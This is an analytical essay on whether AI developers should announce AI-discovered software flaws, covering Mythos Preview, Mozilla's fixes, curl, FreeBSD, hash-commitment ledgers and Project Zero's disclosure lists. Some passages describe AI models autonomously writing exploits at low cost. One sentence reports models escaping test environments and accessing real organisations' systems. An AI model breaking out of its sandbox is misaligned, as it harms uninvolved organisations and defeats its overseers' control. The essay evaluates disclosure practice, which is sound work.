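The argument also works best for one announcement at a time. Each laboratory can truthfully say that its news adds little to what others have published, but rivals are well informed partly because so many people have published their results. If most of those people had kept quiet, each remaining announcement would have revealed more.

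### Who is still surprised?

Major AI developers, security firms and maintainers of popular software should no longer be surprised to hear that an AI has found a flaw. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux kernel maintainer, runs his own AI bug-finder on a desktop computer, according to *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports* (Tom's Hardware). These groups can still learn from news of a large jump in skill, a much lower cost or a kind of flaw that earlier models always missed.

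In the belief model, the bare news that somebody else has succeeded is most useful to a capable team with strong doubts, which here means skilled attackers who still work by hand and think AI is overrated. The group in RAND's study took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit, while Claude needed about four hours for Calif's first FreeBSD exploit. The comparison overstates AI's advantage, because that flaw was fairly easy to exploit and some of the exploits in RAND's study were set aside for part of the time. But a team that learned of the difference could rent a model the same day. Skilled teams that still doubt AI are probably becoming rare, since anyone who hunts for flaws professionally has had many chances to try these tools.

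Less skilled criminals may be surprised more often, but they can't do much with the news alone. The news probably also surprises many organisations that only use the affected software, some of which may have assumed that an old, well-tested program had no serious flaws left.

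## What do defenders and the public gain from announcements?

An organisation that uses the affected software but can't repair it might respond to a convincing warning by installing patches sooner, hiring more people or replacing old systems. A regulator can also require it to take these steps. Several regulators acted in the months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

### Patch deadlines and bank budgets

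In June 2026, CISA ordered US federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws within three days. Nextgov's *CISA directive revamps how agencies prioritize vulnerable systems* (2026) reports that the deadline depends on factors including whether attackers already use the flaw and whether they could automate an attack. In May, CISA had given agencies two weeks to fix Copy Fail, though that flaw might not have qualified for the three-day deadline because an attacker first needs an account on the machine. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, called the directive "an initial step to counter the increased capabilities of those emerging AI models", according to KSL's *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*.

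Butera was talking about the models, which CISA could have learned about from AISI's tests or directly from Anthropic. The directive therefore shows that the government reacted to what AI could do, but not that it needed a public announcement to find out.

The same doubt applies to the most dramatic response. On 7 April, the day of the announcement, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called in the heads of large banks to warn them about Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). A White House adviser later confirmed the meeting. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that Anthropic had already been talking to the government about the model, and thinks the meeting "undoubtedly" reflected those talks. If so, the private talks led to the meeting more than the public announcement did.

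European regulators took longer and asked for more. On 7 July, Buch (2026), in *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, told the most important banks supervised by the European Central Bank (ECB) to submit an action plan by 31 October. The plans had to cover faster patching, and managers had to consider whether they had enough money and staff for it. The ECB also postponed an annual questionnaire about computer systems from September to February so that banks could concentrate on this work. The banks' trade body, AFME, asked the ECB to delay inspections too, because they occupied the same specialists.

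Buch called the danger a long-term shift not tied to any single tool. MPA's *Lenders given stark AI warning by regulators* notes that European regulators did not mention Mythos directly. British institutions did. A group convened by the Bank of England met about Mythos on 22 April and declared the industry "prepared", according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). In May, the FCA, Bank of England and Treasury told financial firms to fix flaws faster and more often, but said their statement set no new expectations.

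These deadlines, meetings and plans don't show that any bank now installs patches sooner. The ECB intended to compare the banks' plans and share its conclusions with them, and that comparison would be a better test.

### Mozilla's 423 fixes

The largest documented gain for defenders was in Mozilla's Firefox browser, and it came from access to Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes 271 of the 423 to the model. Mozilla rated 180 of those 271 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. It generally doesn't build exploits to check its ratings, and an attacker usually needs to combine several flaws to take over the browser.

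Mozilla started this work in February, after Anthropic privately reported a first set of flaws to it. Mozilla built its own scaffold, tried the scaffold with Opus 4.6 and switched to Mythos Preview when it got access. More than 100 people contributed code. Someone who had only read Anthropic's April post would have had no access to Mythos Preview, and few projects could have found that many contributors.

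Mozilla's own account may have helped other projects more. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, but it made twelve of them public early, hoping to make its assessment more believable and persuade other defenders to start searching. It advised them to begin with a simple prompt and any modern model.

Mozilla also described a defence that had worked. Outside researchers had sometimes escaped the browser's sandbox by tampering with prototypes, the templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behaviour. Mozilla locked the prototypes used by the browser's most privileged part, rather than fixing each case separately. It later saw in its logs that the AI had tried this route many times and failed. Other developers can copy such a defence, while attackers mostly learn which route to avoid.

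Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that defenders can now win "decisively". Attackers have had the advantage because they need only one flaw and can spend months of expert work looking for it. If a machine can cheaply find every flaw that an expert can, defenders can remove them all first. This assumes that developers don't keep adding new flaws, but a security patch apparently made Fragnesia exploitable. Users also have to install the fixes, which happens much faster with a browser than with, say, a printer.

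### Why finders say they publish

The Big Sleep team aims to keep the gap between public and private methods small, presumably because it thinks well-funded attackers may already have good methods, in which case publishing a similar one mostly helps people who don't. Those people include maintainers, but also less well-funded attackers, whom Google Project Zero's post doesn't discuss. The post's comparison with fuzzing was modest, so it at least gave maintainers no reason to abandon their fuzzers.

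In mid-April, Percival, FreeBSD's release engineer, asked anyone reporting a security flaw to an open-source project to say whether AI had found it, because "it's important for teams to be aware of the AI state of the art". He said the purpose was not to filter out bad reports, and that reporters who feared a project would ignore them could add that they had checked the findings themselves. Ideally, he wanted them to name the model too, because a project that received many reports from the same tool might start using it proactively.

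The FreeBSD Foundation's AI search for flaws, which began within about two months, follows the same idea. According to Kamdem's announcement, members of the security team would get free access to public AI models. They would use AI only to find and analyse flaws, and would write every patch by hand.

The credits in FreeBSD's advisories gave maintainers less information than Percival wanted. When two more of Carlini's finds came out in April, FreeBSD developer cracauer@ could not tell whether "Claude" meant the public model or Mythos Preview (*Two more FreeBSD security fixes out of Anthropic Claude*). The difference matters to a team choosing a tool, because that day it could have paid to use the public model but had no way to buy access to Mythos Preview.

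AISLE's search of FreeBSD is the clearest case of an announcement that led to fixes. AISLE writes that when Anthropic announced its FreeBSD exploit, "we wondered if the model had missed something". The flaws AISLE then found appear to be the three that FreeBSD fixed on 29 April. One of them would have let a hostile machine on the same local network take full control of a FreeBSD computer. The dates alone could not show that the announcement prompted the search, but AISLE's explanation does. AISLE had a commercial reason to present its search as a reply to a famous competitor, but FreeBSD's users got the patches whatever prompted the search.

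The announcement also led indirectly to a free scanner, which Fort released to answer his critics. Any maintainer or attacker can run it.

### More reports than curl can handle

Announcements might also help maintainers prepare for a flood of reports, though at curl the flood began before the announcements. *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026) dates it to around March. By late May, curl was receiving more than one security report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and most were detailed and well made. Twelve confirmed flaws were waiting for the next release, a record for the project. Stenberg was working more than his usual 50 hours a week, and his wife had told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours.

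Curl's maintainer knew what AI could do, but he needed money and people. He asked companies that rely on curl to pay for more developers, but did not expect much to change. He admitted that he envied projects whose terrible bugs had made headlines, because some of them got funding afterwards. FreeBSD's grant shows that publicity about AI can also come with money, but curl, which runs on billions of devices, was still waiting for funding.

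More searching can also waste maintainers' time. In another AI reporting effort that curl had joined, 41 of 45 findings were real problems, but Stenberg found them mostly trivial and thought curl might reconsider taking part.

### What 198 reviewed reports can support

In April, Anthropic could not describe most of the flaws its model had found, so it used a sample to support its claim of thousands of serious ones. Security contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand. They gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and were within one level of it in 98%. Carlini and colleagues reasoned that if this held for the remaining reports, the model had found over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more high-severity ones.

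The sample is good evidence that the model could usually judge how serious a flaw was, at least in reports like the ones the contractors saw. The contractors agreed with the model on 176 of the 198 reports, or 89%. With a sample this large, the rate for all the reports would probably be between 84% and 93% if Anthropic had chosen the 198 at random.

But Anthropic sends its most severe findings to human reviewers first, so the 198 probably came from near the top of its list. Reports further down may be less clear-cut, even when the model gives them the same rating.

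A single agreement rate for all severity levels is also a poor measure of agreement on the critical ones. The contractors disagreed with the model on 22 of the 198 reports. If the model had rated only 20 reports as critical, the contractors could have downgraded all 20 and still agreed with it 89% of the time. That is an extreme case, and unlikely if the worst flaws were reviewed first, but the post has no breakdown by severity that would rule it out. It is also unclear from the post whether the contractors saw the model's rating before choosing their own, which would have made agreement more likely.

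The contractors were also working for Anthropic, and a maintainer who knows the program may disagree with them. Mozilla's ratings are a better check here because its engineers had to fix the flaws themselves. They rated two-thirds of the 271 as high severity. Firefox is only one program, though, and curl's maintainers reached a very different conclusion.

### "Primarily marketing"

Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026) describes a heated debate since the announcement over whether Mythos Preview would bring a new era of hacking or Anthropic was exaggerating a fairly normal improvement. Stenberg got direct evidence on 6 May, when he received the results of the model's scan of curl. He had accepted Anthropic's offer, made through the Linux Foundation, to give open-source projects access to the model, but the access never came, so someone who had it ran the scan for him.

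The scan covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's security team needed several hours to determine that only one was a vulnerability, and it was minor. Three of the others were shortcomings that curl's documentation already described, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. The results also included about twenty bugs that the model had not classed as vulnerabilities. Stenberg found barely any false alarms among these bugs and praised the explanations of them.

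He concluded that the hype had been "primarily marketing", because he saw no sign that Mythos Preview was much better than the AI tools he had already used. But he agreed with Anthropic's advice to start searching for flaws. He wrote that AI tools in general are far better at this than older tools, and that a project that doesn't use them leaves its flaws for attackers to find.

Many people replied that curl is one of the most thoroughly checked programs in existence, and Stenberg answered that this had taken decades of work. The earlier checking still helps explain his result. Other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, and he accepts that they had removed many of the easier bugs. The curl scan also relied on reading the code, whereas Mozilla's system wrote and ran tests. The curl scan did not test how well Mythos Preview writes exploits, which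 is where Anthropic had reported its biggest improvement.

The security blog flyingpenguin also attacked that claim. Its post *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* (2026) argues, mainly from AISLE's tests and Calif's exploit, that models already on sale could do the same work on the FreeBSD flaw. It adds that another branch of the same code had received a fix in 2007 and concludes that Mythos Preview had simply memorized the answer.

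Carlini replied by email, and the blog published a summary. He confirmed that Mythos Preview had found the flaw, so the blogger revised the account of who found what. He had written one scaffold for finding flaws and another for exploiting them. He changed "Linux" to "FreeBSD" in both, and the model did the rest. He also said that Anthropic had presented the flaw as an example of exploit writing, so tests of whether small models could detect it did not address Anthropic's point.

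The blogger is right that many readers would take "fully autonomously" to mean that nobody had built a scaffold or chosen a target. But changing one name is very little help. The claim about memory is weaker, because a fix in the training data might have taught the model nothing about this flaw. Calif's exploit is a stronger objection, although Calif's operator started with the advisory and guided the model.

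### What the finders have to sell

The blogger also complained about "ads in bug reports" and asked whether the maker of Carlini's keyboard deserved a credit as well. Yet Percival had asked for this kind of information. Naming the tool more precisely makes a credit more useful to maintainers choosing a tool, but also makes it a better advertisement.

AISLE used such credits to promote itself in an article about its FreeBSD finds. In it, Fort claims a tie with Anthropic, writes that AISLE would be "winning" three to two if he counted only April, and ends by inviting organisations to get in touch. The flaws are real, but counting them helps AISLE's sales more than it helps anyone who runs FreeBSD.

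Companies that sell AI tools or want investors benefit from publishing large totals and dramatic firsts, and have less reason to publish how often their tools were wrong. They tend to put the impressive number in the main text and the qualification somewhere less visible. Anthropic, for example, reported 181 Firefox exploits but mentioned the missing sandbox only in a footnote. The blogger adds that the success rate in Anthropic's Firefox evaluation falls to 4.4% without the two flaws that the model exploited most. If that is right, the 181 exploits show that the model could exploit two flaws very reliably, but they are much weaker evidence of how many different flaws it could exploit.

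Anthropic's decision to restrict the model could reflect caution or marketing. The company gave up immediate sales, but "too dangerous to release" is also a memorable way to describe a product.

### What would silence have cost?

If Anthropic had reported flaws to maintainers and given partners the model but said nothing in public, Mozilla would still have had its fixes, FreeBSD would still have patched the flaws Carlini reported, and American officials could still have warned the banks. But AISLE might not have searched FreeBSD that month, Fort would have had no claims to test, and Stenberg could not have told the public that the model did little for curl.

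Silence would also have affected people such as bank directors and hospital managers more than people who look for flaws professionally. The professionals, including attackers, had other ways to follow AI's progress, while directors and managers mostly depend on headlines and letters from regulators. This is the best argument for publicity, but it is stronger for the general warning than for the news about exploits, because nobody outside the intelligence services knows whether a well-funded attacker already had a model that could write exploits as well as Mythos Preview.

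Defenders may have gained only a few weeks from Anthropic's openness, because governments would soon have learned of a model with similar skills from AISI's results for GPT-5.5. It is less clear whether a test report would have received as much attention as a company refusing to release its own product.

Defenders also have to use the time they gain. GLM-5.3, which Anthropic considers comparable to Mythos Preview, came out 18 weeks after the announcement. By then, CISA had issued its new deadlines and the ECB had asked banks for action plans, but the banks did not have to submit them until 11 weeks after anyone could download the model.

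## Can a finder prove the claim without showing others where to look?

Banks and regulators reacted to Anthropic's April announcement although almost nobody outside the company could check it. Schneier on Security wrote that the announcement came with a "barrage of hair-raising anecdotes". Anthropic could have proved much more by publishing the flaws, but attackers would then have used them.

A claim like this has several parts. The flaws must exist and be serious, the finder must have known about them at the time, and an AI must have found them. Each method of proof covers only some of these parts, and each gives something away:

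| Method | What it can prove | Who can check it | What it gives away before the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash commitment (a published fingerprint of a secret report) | The finder had the report by a certain date | Anyone, once the finder publishes the report | Possibility |
| Naming the product and the date of the report | Very little, but the vendor can contradict a false claim | The vendor | Possibility and location |
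| A total without product names | Very little, unless outsiders review a sample | The reviewers | Possibility |
| Details published after the patch | The flaw was real | Anyone with the skill to test it | Nothing beyond the original claim |
| Demonstration on an old, patched flaw | The AI can exploit that flaw | Anyone who can repeat the test | Possibility and method |
| Test by an outside body | The AI can do the tasks in the test | The tester | Possibility |
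| Zero-knowledge proof (a proof that a secret is valid, without the secret) | A named program has a flaw | Anyone with the right software | Possibility and location |

### How to commit to a secret report

A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string of letters and digits. The same document always produces the same string, but changing even a comma produces a completely different one. A finder can use this to make a hash commitment:

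1. The finder writes a full report on the flaw.
2. They run the report through a hash function and publish the resulting string, but not the report.
3. They tell the maintainer about the flaw privately and wait for a patch.
4. They publish the report, and anyone can run it through the same function to see whether the strings match.

A match shows that the report existed when the finder published the string and that nobody has changed it since. In April, Carlini and colleagues used the 224-bit version of SHA-3, a standard hash function. An outsider would need around 2²²⁴ guesses to recover an unpredictable report from its string. A dishonest finder could write many documents, look for two that share a string, and later publish whichever suits them. That would take fewer attempts, about 2¹¹², but this is still far beyond any computer.

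The first figure assumes that nobody can guess the report. Suppose a finder committed only to the sentence "There is a serious flaw in [product name]." An attacker could hash that sentence with 10,000 product names in well under a second and see which one matched. The usual remedy is to add a long random string to the document before hashing it, then publish the string with the document later.

The documents behind Anthropic's newer commitments are hard to guess because they are long and specific. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists their contents, including the location of the flaw, a technical description and the steps to reproduce it. Each document contains a hash of the exploit rather than the exploit itself, so Anthropic can publish the document without revealing the exploit.

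A hash commitment doesn't show that the flaw is real. Carlini and colleagues concede in a footnote that their secret files "could be empty". When the finder publishes the report, people can test the flaw itself, and the hash proves only that the report existed by the date of the commitment.

A finder could also cheat by committing to a thousand guesses about where flaws might be and later publishing only the correct ones. Readers can catch this only if they can see how many commitments the finder never opened. Anthropic's rules deal with this by keeping withdrawn hashes on display, although an entry withdrawn before publication shows only its hash and date.

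A commitment also doesn't prove that an AI found the vulnerability. The blog flyingpenguin questioned which model had found the FreeBSD flaw. According to its timeline, Mythos Preview had been available inside Anthropic since 24 February, a month before FreeBSD's advisory, so either model could have found it. Carlini settled the matter by email. A hash from early March would have shown that Anthropic had the report by then, but not who or what had written it. A complete record of the model's run would be better evidence, but it would also disclose the method.

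### What happened to the April commitments?

Anthropic's post of 7 April contained 15 hashes. Readers could learn more from the labels beside the hashes than from the hashes themselves. For example, they learned that Mythos Preview had found a way to bypass a smartphone's lock screen and a way to shut down an operating system remotely.

Carlini and colleagues promised to replace each hash with a link to the document no later than 135 days (90 plus 45) after reporting the flaw. For flaws they had reported by the day of the post, the deadline was 20 August at the latest. But they did not publish the report dates, and they were still reporting some of the flaws, so an outsider could not tell when the link for a particular hash was overdue.

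In mid-July the post still showed all 15 hashes without links. One of them was for a certificate flaw that had become public on the morning of the announcement. Anthropic had been slow to provide proof that could no longer help an attacker much, though it had not broken its promise, since the deadline was still a month away.

The unnamed virtual machine monitor was probably Firecracker, which Amazon makes. NVD's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a flaw that closely fits Anthropic's description. It lets the administrator of a guest machine write outside the permitted memory and perhaps run code on the host. The database received the entry from Amazon on 7 April, the same day as Anthropic's post, and AWS (2026) thanked Anthropic for reporting the flaw. If this is the flaw Anthropic described, withholding the name protected it for only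 a few hours. Amazon's confirmation was also better evidence than the hash, because it came from the company that had to fix the flaw.

In May, Anthropic opened a public ledger with a hash for each flaw. An entry starts with only the hash and a date. Anthropic adds the severity after telling the maintainer, then the project's name and the type of flaw when the disclosure period ends. By 2 November, it had listed 7,349 hashes and reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects (Anthropic, 2026).

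The ledger does not show whether Anthropic met its August deadline. It includes flaws in Firecracker and FreeBSD that seem to correspond to two of the April hashes, but it uses a longer version of SHA-3, so its hashes can't match the ones from April. To prove these are the flaws it had in April, Anthropic would have to publish the original documents.

The dates in the ledger are also weaker evidence than they look. When the ledger opened, Anthropic wrote that people could use the ledger to prove a finding's "existence and commitment date". In the November edition, Anthropic dropped that wording and explained that the dates come from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the hash. An outsider can therefore be sure only that a hash existed by the time somebody saved a copy of the page.

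Proof of when a flaw was found matters when two finders claim it. About three weeks after the ledger opened, Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, noted several entries in which the patch seemed older than Anthropic's report to the maintainer. He compared them to an OpenSSL flaw that AISLE had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. If Anthropic had also found such a flaw early, it could prove this with a hash that others had already seen, but not with a date from its own records.

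Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, also checked whether Anthropic was keeping to its schedule. Anthropic had revealed 27 flaws, while ten others were more than 90 days old and still secret. He found conflicting targets in its policy. One passage set publication for 90 days or the release of the patch, whichever came first, while another set it for 45 days after the patch. The famous FreeBSD flaw had no entry at the time. One has since been added, but the flaw had been public for months by then, so the entry can't show who knew about it first.

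By November the ledger linked to nearly 100 public CVE records, so Anthropic had published much more. A reader can download the document behind an entry, hash it and compare the result with the entry. But this evidence arrived months after the banks and regulators had reacted, which is a drawback of any method that delays publishing the details.

### Project Zero names the product

In a trial that began on 29 July 2025, Google Project Zero publishes the vendor, the product, the report date and the 90-day deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw. It leaves out how serious the flaw is, whereas Anthropic's ledger shows the severity of unfixed flaws but hides the product. Big Sleep joined the trial with its own list.

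The list was meant to get fixes to users sooner. After a chip maker repairs its driver, phone makers still have to add the repaired version to their own software. Tim Willis of Project Zero calls the delay between those two steps the "upstream patch gap". A phone maker that sees the chip maker on the list can ask about the fix and prepare for it.

The list doesn't prove that a flaw exists, but a false entry would be risky because Apple or Microsoft could publicly deny having received a report. By contrast, nobody can contradict a hash until the finder reveals the text behind it. The list also doesn't show whether a person or an AI found the flaw.

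Willis insists that the policy is "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". Project Zero withholds technical details, demonstration code and anything else it thinks would materially help someone find the flaw until the deadline. Willis accepts that vendors who supply software directly to users may get unwelcome attention and no benefit, but says they account for a minority of the team's reports.

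The team's view that a product name hardly helps attackers is more convincing for a single flaw than for a long series. By 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero (2026) had listed 35 flaws in Apple's "Image Codecs", the code that reads picture files, all reported since 25 August. Fourteen were reported on a single day, and 25 were still unfixed. An attacker can infer that Project Zero has a productive way of searching that code and that more flaws probably remain. Image-reading code was already a popular target, so skilled attackers may have learned little from the list about where to look. But they can also use it to estimate roughly how long they have before the fixes arrive, and an attacker with a cheap AI scanner can search one component quickly.

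In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025), security writer Bruce Schneier welcomed the trial's extra pressure on vendors but worried that a notice without a severity rating could cause unnecessary panic. He also pointed out that Google gains when it reduces confidence in its competitors' products.

Ian McKellar, a reader of his blog, replied that half the listed flaws were in Google's own products. This was true of the first six. *Google Project Zero to publicly announce bugs within a week*, in The Record, reports that three of them were in a Google product called BigWave. It is no longer true of the 107 reports listed for 2026, of which 14 concern Google's products and 44 Apple's. This may reflect where the team searched rather than any wish to embarrass Apple. The list embarrasses Google too, since five of the six flaws that had passed their deadline by November were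 in Android or Google's Pixel phones.

The two yearly lists allow a rough check on how quickly vendors respond. The 2025 figures come from the final update by Google Project Zero (2025) in March 2026, with one repeated entry removed:

| | Reported in 2025 | Reported in 2026, up to 3 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 39 | 107 |
| Closed, usually with a fix | 38 | 57 |
| Median time to close | 75 days | 42 days |
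| Closed after more than 90 days | 13 | 3 |
| Open, deadline not yet reached | 0 | 44 |
| Open, deadline passed | 1 | 6 |

The drop from 75 to 42 days doesn't show that the trial made vendors faster. The 2026 figure leaves out the 50 open reports, some of which will take a long time, and the lists cover different products. In 2026, for instance, the small FreeType project closed four reports within four days. A fair test would compare similar flaws in the same products, with and without a public notice.

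The lists also contain little information about the delay that the trial was meant to shorten. One column gives the date the first known user's device had the fix. Of the 57 closed reports from 2026, 46 have "Unknown" in this column and the other 11 have the day of the fix, mostly because companies such as Microsoft and Oracle send updates directly to users. The only such delay that either list clearly records is in the 2025 list, where a Samsung phone got its fix 21 days after Samsung closed the report.

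Neither list records attacks, so they can't show whether the notices did harm. To find out, someone would have to compare how often attackers used listed flaws and similar unlisted ones before they were patched. Google has kept the trial going for 15 months, which suggests that it has not seen serious harm, but Google is judging its own policy.

### Totals without names

A finder can avoid revealing where the flaws are by publishing only a total, as Anthropic did in April, but outsiders then have almost nothing to check. Before the ledger existed, Garrity searched the public CVE records and found 40 that might be linked to Anthropic's researchers, according to daily.dev's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing CVE count is still guesswork*. He could tie only one, the FreeBSD flaw, to Project Glasswing.

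Outside reviewers can make a total more believable without publicly revealing where the flaws are. Security firms working for Anthropic had reviewed 6,376 findings by November and confirmed 94% of them. That figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix, and Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure. Maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported.

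The dashboard also has the breakdown by severity that was missing in April, for 1,868 findings:

| Rating by Anthropic's model | Findings | Firms gave the same rating |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 302 | 170 (56%) |
| High | 1,128 | 1,079 (96%) |
| Medium | 404 | 367 (91%) |
| Low | 34 | 27 (79%) |

Overall agreement was 88%, almost the same as the 89% in April, but agreement on the critical flaws was much lower. The firms lowered 132 of the model's 302 critical ratings, most of them to high, and raised 19 other findings to critical, leaving 189 critical flaws.

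These later findings show that an overall agreement rate was a poor basis for April's estimate of over a thousand more critical flaws. They can't disprove the estimate, because they are a different sample and come from several Claude models. Anthropic says the firms tend to give lower ratings because they know more about each project's own rules for rating flaws.

Even the count of reported flaws was unreliable. In November, Anthropic lowered three of its totals after discovering that many of its findings duplicated one another. Readers of the public ledger could not have noticed the duplicates, because two reports on the same flaw produce unrelated hashes.

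Companies that receive the reports can also vouch for a finder. Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks credited Mythos Preview with finding more flaws than their usual methods could have, according to Quartz (2026). Such statements are fairly convincing because vendors have little reason to exaggerate the number of flaws in their own products, although both companies had privileged access to the model. Vendors have usually fixed the flaws before they speak publicly, so their statements reveal little that attackers can use against updated machines.

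### Tests on old flaws and simulated networks

A developer can use known flaws to show that its model has the necessary skill, instead of proving that the model has found particular new ones. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known memory flaws in the Linux kernel from 2024 and 2025. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable and tried to write an exploit for each, combining the flaw with others where necessary. More than half of the attempts succeeded.

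The researchers published two of these exploits in detail. One cost under $1,000 and took half a day, and the other cost under $2,000 and took less than a day. Both needed a special permission that most well-protected machines don't grant. Maintainers had patched the flaws more than a year earlier, so other experts could check the explanations without learning about any unpatched flaw.

This is good evidence that the model can write exploits, but it doesn't show that the model can find new flaws, since people and conventional tools had already found these. The model may also have remembered some of the answers, and in a few other cases it referred to published exploit guides. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this explains their two examples, because the model wrote equally sophisticated exploits for new flaws, but those were still secret. They also chose the two examples they thought showed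 the model at its best. An independent tester could avoid both problems by picking flaws at random from those disclosed after the model's training ended.

A published walkthrough can still help attackers, even though the flaw it describes is harmless on updated machines. It reveals more than a hash does, because attackers can learn techniques that may work on other flaws and see from the cost figures that turning an old patch into an attack has become affordable.

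Outside testers offer a more independent check. AISI ran Mythos Preview on its simulated company network and confirmed, without naming a flaw in any real product, that the model could carry out a long attack. AISI does not sell models, so most readers have more reason to trust its results than a developer's own. But the test supported only the general claim that the model was skilled at attacks. It did not check whether Anthropic had found thousands of flaws in real software.

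Such tests can also go wrong. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models had reached the internet from outside testing environments and gained access to the systems of three real organisations.

### Could a finder prove a flaw mathematically?

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without showing them why. For example, suppose you have a red ball and a green ball, and a colour-blind friend thinks they are identical. The friend holds one in each hand, puts them behind their back, and either swaps them or doesn't. You then say whether they were swapped. If the balls were identical, you would have a 50% chance of being right each time, and about a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers, the friend can be confident that the colours differ, but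 still doesn't know which ball is red.

The same idea could work for a flaw. The secret would be an input that makes a program misbehave. In outline, the finder would need to:

1. Agree with the checker on the exact version of the program and on what counts as a flaw, such as writing outside the permitted memory.
2. Run the program on the secret input and record every step.
3. Produce a mathematical proof that each step follows the program's rules and that the run ends in the forbidden behaviour.
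4. Give the checker the proof but not the input.

The checker would then know that the program had a real flaw, which a hash alone can't show. The proof requires more computation as the program takes more steps, so it is much easier to produce for a small function than for a whole browser. The definition in the first step also limits what the proof shows. If the proof shows only that the program crashes, the checker doesn't learn whether an attacker could take control of it.

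The checker has to know which program the proof is about, so an ordinary proof of this kind reveals which program has the flaw. A finder could partly hide this by proving that at least one of 50 listed programs has a flaw. An attacker who already assumes that all 50 have undiscovered flaws would learn almost nothing about where to look. However, the proof would take more work, and users of the listed programs would not know whether they were affected.

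A zero-knowledge proof of the flaw would not prove that an AI had found it. A finder could in principle also prove that a particular model's calculations had produced the report, but this would take far more computation than proving the flaw because a large model performs so many calculations. Even that proof would not rule out the possibility that a person had described the flaw in the prompt.

### A better proof is also a stronger signal

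Rivals and attackers can infer from any of these methods that the finder has probably succeeded, and a better proof leaves them less doubt. In the earlier example of teams deciding whether to try, even a fairly weak claim raised the sceptical team's chance of success from zero to 59%, provided the goal was feasible. A much stronger claim raised it to 99%, so a perfect proof could add at most one more percentage point.

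If real sceptics behave like this team, most of the harm from confirming that such a result is possible happens before the proof is very strong. A developer that has already announced a moderately credible result would therefore reveal less by proving it than it did by announcing it. What others learn also depends on what the proof covers. Outside tests are particularly informative for rival developers because they confirm what the model can do. A zero-knowledge proof about one program mostly informs people who might attack that program.

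A finder can give less away by proving the claim to fewer people. Maintainers need the full report anyway, and a government tester can try the model without publishing the results. The public then has to trust those people, and the secret becomes harder to keep as more people know it. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations, but someone interviewed by Fortune (2026) estimated that thousands of their employees probably had access, and thought a leak was nearly inevitable.
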